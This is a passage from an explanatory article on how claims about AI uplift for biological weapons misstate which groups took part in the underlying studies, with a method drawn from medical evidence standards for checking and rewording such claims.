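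The review's wording has some basis in the paper. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI "did improve cell culture performance", by which they mean that people needed less time and fewer attempts. The difference in time was significant (p = 0.02). It is therefore accurate to say that beginners with AI succeeded sooner at growing cells, but the claim that significantly more of them succeeded is true only among people who kept attending.

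Restricting the finding to people who persisted for eight weeks also changes the group it is about. They were not a random selection of beginners, and nobody could have identified them on the first day. Someone worried about a determined amateur might still reasonably care more about them than about those who gave up.

### How often citations go wrong elsewhere

Nobody has measured how often reviews of AI and biology misreport their sources, so it is impossible to know whether this one is unusual. The nearest figures come mostly from medicine, where Baethge and Jergas put the rate of quotation error at 16.9%. At that rate, a table of 11 entries would contain about two errors. But the average is a poor guide to any particular literature, because they calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The studies they pooled also mostly examined original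 journal articles and rarely looked at reviews or reports published outside journals.

A change of group could count as either a minor or a serious error. One early study classed it as a minor error when a paper referred to "42 patients" but its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. This is much like counting RAND's participants instead of its plans. Serious errors include citing a paper for a claim about a condition that the paper never mentions.

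Quotation accuracy has not improved, although *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated a higher total error rate, 25.4%, than the 2025 analysis did. The two rates cannot be compared directly because they were calculated differently. Many of the underlying studies reported the number of references checked, and authors cite each reference about one and a half times on average. The 2025 analysis therefore estimated the missing number of quotations and divided the errors by that number. The error rate in the older studies is 17.0% when calculated the same way.

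### How reviews multiply a claim

Error rates treat each citation separately. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) instead traces one claim through a whole literature. The claim is that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease accumulates in, and damages, the muscles of people with a particular muscle disease. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers that addressed this claim and mapped the 675 citations they made when discussing it.

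Ten of the papers had original data that bore directly on the claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Two of the other six came from the same laboratory as the four, so other researchers apparently avoided citing the six because of their results rather than who wrote them.

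Greenberg found that 95% of the citation paths supporting the claim ran through four reviews by a single research group, which added no new data on whether the claim was true. A citation path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Reviews can multiply these paths. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 paths from a later paper to an experiment.

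Some papers also changed the meaning of what they cited. One study had found no trace of the protein in three of five patients and a little in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and within ten years their citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths. Other papers stated a hypothesis about the timing of the damage as fact. Of the 37 citations supporting that idea, nine led to papers that did not address timing.

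Some of this has also happened in AI and biology, where writers counted the national commission's paper as further support for the RAND study it had cited. But Greenberg's main finding, that researchers overlooked contrary results, may not apply to this field, though no one has mapped the citations to check. Writers on AI and biology disagree openly about the danger, and each side has reason to publicise studies that the other would rather ignore.

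*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies a similar method to two often-repeated claims about farming, with citation networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. The researchers followed each citation chain to its last document and checked whether that document contained the claim and, if so, whether it cited anything. That test would catch an invented statistic, but it would miss most of the citation errors in AI and biology, because those chains are short and end in real studies with real numbers. The errors are about who took part in the studies.

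### From mice to people

The closest equivalent to citation drift that has been measured is the reporting of animal or cell studies as if they were about humans. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases from 20 British universities, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. Of the 105 releases about research on animals, cells or computer simulations, 36% made a stronger claim about humans than the paper did.

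News stories exaggerated in this way 86% of the time when the release did, but only 10% of the time when it did not. Journalists might have made the same mistake without the release, because something in the paper could have misled both them and the press office. Still, the gap is large enough to make the release a good place to look first for the source of an exaggeration. Half of the exaggerated releases led to news coverage, compared with 43% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

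Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work with releases from 2014 and 2015. News stories were again more likely to exaggerate when the press release did (72%, against 9% when it did not). But the share of releases that exaggerated from animals to humans had fallen from 36% to 21%. Bratton and colleagues suggest this may be because British universities had meanwhile agreed to mention animal research in their press releases. If so, requiring releases to state who or what was studied reduced this kind of exaggeration, though the evidence is only a comparison between years.

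Publicity about the problem may also help. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases overstated cause and effect in 2014, and 13% did in 2015, after the earlier study of health news had attracted wide attention. The confidence intervals overlap, and other changes could explain the drop.

Both teams used the journal article as their baseline, so they could not count exaggeration that was already in it. By that standard, a press release that repeated the MIT paper's phrase "people without laboratory training" would contain no error.

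### Summaries written by AI

Many readers now learn about studies from chatbots. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It checked whether the summaries dropped a limit such as "many" or "75%", moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Three of the models broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how broad their conclusions were.

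Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one such instruction, so different wording might work better.

They also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with specialists' summaries of the same articles. In their abstract, they describe the AI summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad conclusions. That figure is an odds ratio (4.85), so describing it as "times more likely" exaggerates the difference, as with the "four times as accurate" figure for novices. The exaggeration can be large. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The summaries were therefore 3.25 times as likely to contain one, but the odds ratio is 7.4.

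A summary of the laboratory trial could easily go wrong in the same way. "Beginners with AI did not complete the tasks significantly more often" could be shortened to "AI does not help beginners", which loses the date, the models and the uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee did not measure how often a summary replaces one group with another, such as students with terrorists. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so their percentages can't be used to judge current models. The forum reviewer used chatbots to look for papers, but nothing indicates that AI introduced the review's errors.

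### Preprints, system cards and speed

Researchers who study press releases assume that a scientific paper comes first and publicity follows, but a system card serves as both. The company that ran the trial also sells the model, writes the only account of the results and chooses which details to include. When a card leaves out the scores behind a chart, as the Mythos Preview card did, reviewers have to estimate them and have no journal article to check their estimates against.

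Preprints can also change after someone cites them. The June 2025 version of Brent and McKelvey's paper has "users" where the December version has "motivated users". A reader who checked an accurate quotation of the June version against the December one would think the person quoting it had changed the group.

The rapid turnover of AI models probably limits some of these errors and helps others persist. The claim Greenberg traced gathered more than 220,000 supportive citation paths over 15 years, while a trial of AI models begins to go out of date within months. But a newer trial does not remove the older sentence from documents that contain it, and people can copy it again, as Senator Budd's office did with its description of the MIT exercise.

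## How to check which group a claim rests on

A legislative aide or peer reviewer can catch most changes of group by using public documents and working through these steps in order:

1. Find the original study, not a summary of it.
2. Copy the description of the participants from the methods section, word for word.
3. Identify the control group, and check whether its members had the same level of skill as the people who used AI.
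4. Note the task, the AI model and the date.
5. Write down whom the claim is about, next to who took part.
6. If the two differ, look for a transfer argument and grade it.
7. Rewrite the claim so that it names the participants.

The wording in the methods section matters because a paper's summary may describe the group too broadly. The MIT paper's summary did, and the 2023 Senate release repeated that description.

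Several tools from medicine help with these steps, because doctors often have to decide whether a trial's result applies to patients who weren't in it. A newer standard covers AI companies' reports. Nobody designed these tools to check a sentence in a speech, so the reader still has to do some of the work.

### Setting the claim beside the study

People who write medical guidelines divide a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) advises them to write a "target PICO" for the question they want to answer and compare it with the PICO of the available studies. The paper is part of a guide to GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence.

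Suppose a briefing states that AI does not help amateurs make biological weapons, and cites the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The comparison would look like this:

| | The claim | The trial |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Amateurs | 153 adults from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates and half from biological fields, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
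| Intervention | AI, with no model or date | Models from three companies in summer 2025, without safety filters |
| Comparison | Not stated | Similar people with the internet but no AI |
| Outcome | Making a weapon | Three harmless laboratory tasks |

The populations differ, but the outcomes probably differ more. The table can also include details that the word "AI" doesn't convey. For example, everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. Amateurs without that training might get less out of the same models.

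Guyatt and colleagues point out that a study gives direct evidence only about the people who enrolled, who may differ from the people the researchers were looking for. The students in OpenAI's 2024 study, for instance, were more experienced than the company had expected. It is therefore worth copying both the entry rule and the table of who took part.

PICO's weakness is that it sets no minimum level of detail, so someone can write "novices" in both population boxes and conclude that they match.

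### What CONSORT requires about participants

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials. Researchers should report the eligibility criteria, where the trial ran, how many people were assigned to each group and lost from it, and a table of each group's characteristics at the start. A companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, explains that readers need the full criteria "to judge to whom the results of a trial apply". It adds that the recruitment method also matters, because people who answer an advertisement may differ from those who are referred.

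The guide also recommends including the eligibility criteria in the abstract. Hong and colleagues give them in the paper, but their abstract uses only the word "novice" and doesn't define it. The abstract's conclusion does limit the result to "mid-2025 LLMs", a detail that many later accounts omit.

Researchers can follow CONSORT and still describe their finding too broadly. Under the guide, an abstract's conclusion needs only a "general interpretation of the results", with no reminder to name the participants. The 2025 revision also removed the separate item on generalisability, which is now one of several topics under limitations. A trial of ten badly chosen people could satisfy all 30 items, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the checklist to assess quality.

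One CONSORT item covers the skill of the people who deliver a treatment, such as surgeons and physiotherapists. It is relevant to uplift studies because participants have to operate the chatbot, and in that respect they are more like the surgeon than the patient. The companion guide cites an analysis of 167,208 patients with coronary stents, in which doctors and hospitals that did more of the procedures had better outcomes. It warns that a treatment that works well in experienced hands may give different results elsewhere. CONSORT doesn't specifically require researchers to report participants' experience with chatbots, but a reviewer could reasonably ask for it for this reason.

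### What STREAM requires about participants

*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies to the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Its first version has 28 criteria, three of which cover human comparison scores. A company should state how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, and how much time and what resources they had. If it calls them experts, it must give their field and their education or professional experience. For full credit, it must also describe how it recruited them and disclose likely biases, such as drawing everyone from one research group. The company's report must include all of this, even if another organisation did the testing, so an aide doesn't have to search for it elsewhere.

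The criterion on testing conditions protects against false alarms. If people have too little time or motivation, they score badly, and the model looks more dangerous by comparison.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google gave no human scores for it.

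A claim can name the right people and still mislead if the people and the model took different versions of a test. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its earlier model o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the test that asked for a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The virologists' average of about 22% comes from this harder format, in which o3 scored about twice as high as they did. Comparing their average with 59% would wrongly suggest that o3 scored 2.7 times as high. Reed and colleagues put scores from the two formats side by side in one of their charts, though they disclose this in the caption.

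The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, which is its main gap. An appendix offers preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends stating how the study defined "novice" and collecting data on participants' education, biology background and experience with AI. It also warns about convenience samples, since an AI company's employees may be better with technology than most attackers, and people with security clearances may know much more about the subject.

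Like CONSORT, STREAM assesses how well a company reports a test, not how good the test was. It requires the company to explain which threat the test is relevant to, so the target population should be clear. But it doesn't specifically require a reason for using one group's scores as evidence about another. A company could fully describe the virologists in its test, draw a conclusion about novices without justifying it, and still do well on the standard.

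### Checking the control group and the date

If the AI group is made up of beginners and the control group includes biologists, the difference between their results does not measure uplift. It is easy to mistake this kind of difference for uplift in the results for RAND's extra teams.

A control group can also be unsuitable because some of its members used AI. *GRADE concept 4* (2023) treats this as a form of indirectness, meaning a mismatch between the study and the question. How much it matters depends on how many members used AI and how large the apparent effect is.

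Guyatt and colleagues describe cancer research in which patients on an older drug could switch to the newer one if their illness progressed. The newer drug still did better, so switching could not explain its advantage and had probably reduced it. If the two groups had done equally well, nobody could have told whether the drugs were equally good or the switching had hidden a difference. Similarly, if a control group secretly uses AI, that does little to undermine a finding of uplift, but it is a good reason to doubt a null result.

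Hong and colleagues checked whether people in the internet-only group had used AI. In exit surveys, four of the 76 admitted to occasionally using it to help with the study. Leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but the null result doesn't appear to come from AI use in that group.

The date matters because a correct result can stop applying. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. The virus then changed, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs worked much less well against the new variants. With no new trials available, a World Health Organization panel treated the old ones as very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. AI models change at least as quickly. Later work found that 2026 models avoid some of the mistakes that misled beginners in the laboratory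 trial, so that trial's null result is likewise weaker evidence for claims about current models.

### Grading the transfer argument

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. If the study and the question differ in a way that would probably change the size of the effect, reviewers lower the rating by one level, or sometimes two. *GRADE Leitlinien*, a German edition of an earlier GRADE guideline, has a useful test for differences between groups of people. The test is whether biological or social factors differ enough that one would expect a substantially different effect.

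Guyatt and colleagues also indicate how often each kind of mismatch justifies a lower rating in medicine:

| Part of the question | How likely a lower rating is in medicine | The equivalent problem in AI and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Low, because relative effects are usually similar | Experts and novices may differ in what they can learn from a model |
| Intervention | Intermediate | Newer models, or different safeguards |
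| Comparison | Substantial, for new drugs when a good treatment already exists | A control group with different skills, or one that used AI |
| Outcome | High, for indirect measures of what matters to patients | A written plan or test score in place of laboratory work |

The first row is the least safe to borrow from medicine, because it assumes that relative effects are the same in groups with different starting risks. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain this assumption in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. In one of their examples, compression stockings reduce the risk of symptomless blood clots on long flights by 90%. They apply that reduction to both low-risk travellers, whose rate falls from 10 to 1 per 1,000, and high-risk travellers, whose rate falls from 20 to 2. There is evidence from medicine that relative effects are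 fairly stable across groups like these. Nobody has established that AI multiplies the success rates of experts and novices by the same amount, so a reviewer should not assume that an effect measured in one group applies to the other.

GRADE rates evidence, not the arguments people make from it, so an aide needs a simpler scale for a transfer argument. The argument may be absent, reasoned or tested. It is absent if the writer just replaces one group with another. It is reasoned if the writer explains why the groups should respond similarly, and readers can then judge the explanation. Brent and McKelvey's argument is reasoned because they openly argue that written instructions can replace tacit knowledge.

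An argument for applying a finding to another group is tested if there are data on whether the trait that separates the groups changes the effect. Suppose someone wants to apply the laboratory trial's findings to beginners who are less academically able than its participants. Among participants with only the internet, those who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that reasoning scores changed the effect of AI on that task (p = 0.90). Less able beginners would therefore probably succeed less often, but there is no particular reason to expect a different uplift from AI. The test covered only one task, and it was weak because the trial was small.

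A reviewer might give a low rating to the evidence that mid-2025 AI did little to help people with no science background in a laboratory. The trial was randomised, so the evidence starts at high, but it drops one level because the result is imprecise and another because few participants came from outside science. If the claim is about making a weapon, the rating drops at least one more level, to very low, because the trial used harmless tasks. Another reviewer could reasonably choose a different rating.

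A lower rating for the evidence doesn't indicate whether the true effect is larger or smaller. Showing that the evidence for a reassuring or alarming claim is weak provides no evidence for the opposite claim.

### A passage from congressional testimony

Jassi Pannu, a doctor and assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 17 December 2025. The written statement, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), includes two claims that bear on who could misuse AI.

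One of Pannu's claims is that, according to the Virology Capabilities Test, "some LLMs now outperform expert virologists". This passes the check because Pannu names the test and the people whose scores the models beat, and makes no claim about novices. Pannu also keeps this description of what models can do separate from the discussion of risks, and adds that models did not yet outperform experts on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Pannu could have been stricter by mentioning that the virologists answered written questions without AI.

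The other claim is in the discussion of risks. Pannu writes that biology information from LLMs "could potentially enable a bad actor", such as a terrorist group, to carry out an attack. That statement is about what might happen, so it doesn't need study participants. But Pannu then introduces the term "uplift" and writes, "AI uplift increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack." The target population is everyone who uses AI, and Pannu names no study population in the passage. A note after "uplift" cites a paper from GovAI, a research institute, on converting capability evaluations into risk assessments. An aide would probably have to follow that paper's references to find anyone who took part in a test.

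The sentence may only be a definition, which wouldn't need participants either. But it reads like a finding, and it doesn't match how researchers measure uplift. In a made-up example, a task requires a score of 7, and AI raises beginners' average score from 2 to 4. If nobody reaches 7, the uplift is two points but the number of capable people doesn't increase. That number also stays the same if AI helps an already capable expert work faster.

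The sentence has no transfer argument, so it rates as "absent" on the scale above. A small change would fix it: "If AI enables people to do work they could not otherwise do, it increases the number who could carry out an attack." It would be unfair to criticise Pannu for leaving out the large laboratory trial or the study of novices on written questions, which were not published until February 2026. Checking the date of a claim includes checking what evidence existed at the time.

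Elsewhere in the statement, Pannu distinguishes between groups of users, noting that specialised biological AI models are often meant for expert scientists, though AI agents are making them more accessible to non-experts. Pannu also asks Congress to fund the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track LLMs using benchmarks and evaluations. This could supply the missing evidence about users if some of the evaluations include human participants.

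### A finding from the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research on AI risks, and about 100 experts contributed to it. According to its press release, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after testing before release "could not rule out the possibility that systems could meaningfully help novices" develop biological weapons.

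The target population is novices, and the sentence doesn't mention who took part in the tests. At least some of the tests had no participants, such as those Anthropic used for its lower threshold with Claude Opus 4.5.

The sentence still passes, because it reports only that companies could not rule something out. Tests without novices can support that, because a company whose model beats the experts can no longer cite low benchmark scores to rule it out. A claim that testing "found" that AI helps novices would require tests with novices.

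The sentence is accurate but not very informative. A careless test of three people couldn't rule out much either, so readers need to know how good the tests were before deciding how worried to be. A fuller version might read, "In 2025 several AI companies strengthened safeguards because their tests, some of which involved no human users, could not rule out meaningful help to novices." Anyone who shortens the original to "tests show that AI helps novices make weapons" introduces an error that the original doesn't contain.

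Anyone quoting the finding should go to the report itself, because summaries select different parts of its discussion of biological and chemical risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* mentions the report's substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making biological and chemical weapons, but the press release's sentence about novices leaves this out. The discussion is in section 2.1.4, starting on page 64, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author. The report has 1,451 references, so finding the study behind a particular sentence may take some work.

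### Wordings that name the participants

Medical reviews offer a good model for the rewritten claim. Schünemann and colleagues recommend that a summary table begin with a short description of the population that the evidence covers, which may be narrower than the one in the review's question. They also recommend giving the results with and without the treatment, as well as the relative effect. The same approach works for three common kinds of result in AI and biology:

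| Kind of result | If there is room for one sentence | If there is room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Experts did better with AI | Biologists with doctoral-level training wrote better virology plans with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the internet alone. | Ten such experts averaged 0.67 out of 1 with the model, and 11 others averaged about 0.34 with the internet. The plans still had serious errors. The trial included no laboratory work and nobody with less training. |
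| No clear effect on novices | In a 2025 trial, laboratory beginners, mostly undergraduates, did not finish core tasks significantly more often with AI, but the trial could have missed a doubling. | Four of 77 finished with AI, and five of 76 with only the internet. Half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. AI may have cut the completion rate to a quarter or raised it 2.6-fold. |
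| A model beat experts on a benchmark | OpenAI's o3 answered written virology questions better than virologists who did not use AI. | The model scored 44%, and the virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties, with internet access. Nobody answered with the model's help, so the scores do not measure uplift. |

The range in the second row, 0.24 to 2.62, is the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates. If a writer finds the interval too technical to include, the warning about a doubling is still worth keeping.

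The short versions are only slightly longer than the claims they replace. If they are still too long, a writer can leave out the size of the effect but still say who the participants were. "A trial with biology experts found a benefit" is vague, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finding about amateurs.

### Acting on imperfect proxies

Policymakers could object that this procedure sets an impossible standard, because nobody can recruit terrorists for a trial and a government that waits for direct evidence may act too late. They could also object that if every claim has to mention students or volunteers, opponents of a policy will always have an excuse to dismiss the evidence.

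But people can still use a proxy after naming it as one. Guyatt and colleagues argue that even very uncertain indirect evidence is better than none, and they criticise guideline panels that say there is no evidence when they lack only direct evidence. For example, a guideline on pancreatitis in children found very little research on antibiotics in that age group, so it based its recommendation on studies of adults and acknowledged that this made the recommendation less certain.

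Indirect evidence, which comes from a different group, can be better than direct evidence. Reviewers wanted to know whether mechanical heart valves, which require blood thinners, cause more bleeding in patients on dialysis. They rated the studies of dialysis patients very low because the studies were so weak. Five randomised trials in other patients found that a blood thinner roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. The reviewers lowered their rating of this evidence because the patients were different, but still considered it moderately certain. Similarly, a large, careful trial with students could be a better guide to untrained attackers than a tiny trial with people who resemble those attackers more closely.

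Panels also use indirect evidence without saying so. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of medical recommendations that panels had labelled as expert opinion, most of which rested on indirect evidence. Not disclosing that evidence made the recommendations harder to check without making them any stronger.

Some opponents will use the word "students" to attack the claim, but they could find the word in the methods section anyway. It would be unfair for an aide to check only the other side's claims, so the best place to start is the claim the aide most wants to use.

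How much certainty a policy needs also depends on the consequences of being wrong. AI companies have added safeguards as a precaution, without having measured how much their models help novices. A government can also act as a precaution and give that as its reason.

Knowing which group a claim rests on can also help in choosing a policy. Pannu recommends that Congress require companies that make synthetic DNA to check both their customers and the sequences those customers order. Evidence that AI mainly helps outsiders would strengthen the case for checking customers, while evidence that it mainly helps trained biologists would strengthen the case for checking sequences.
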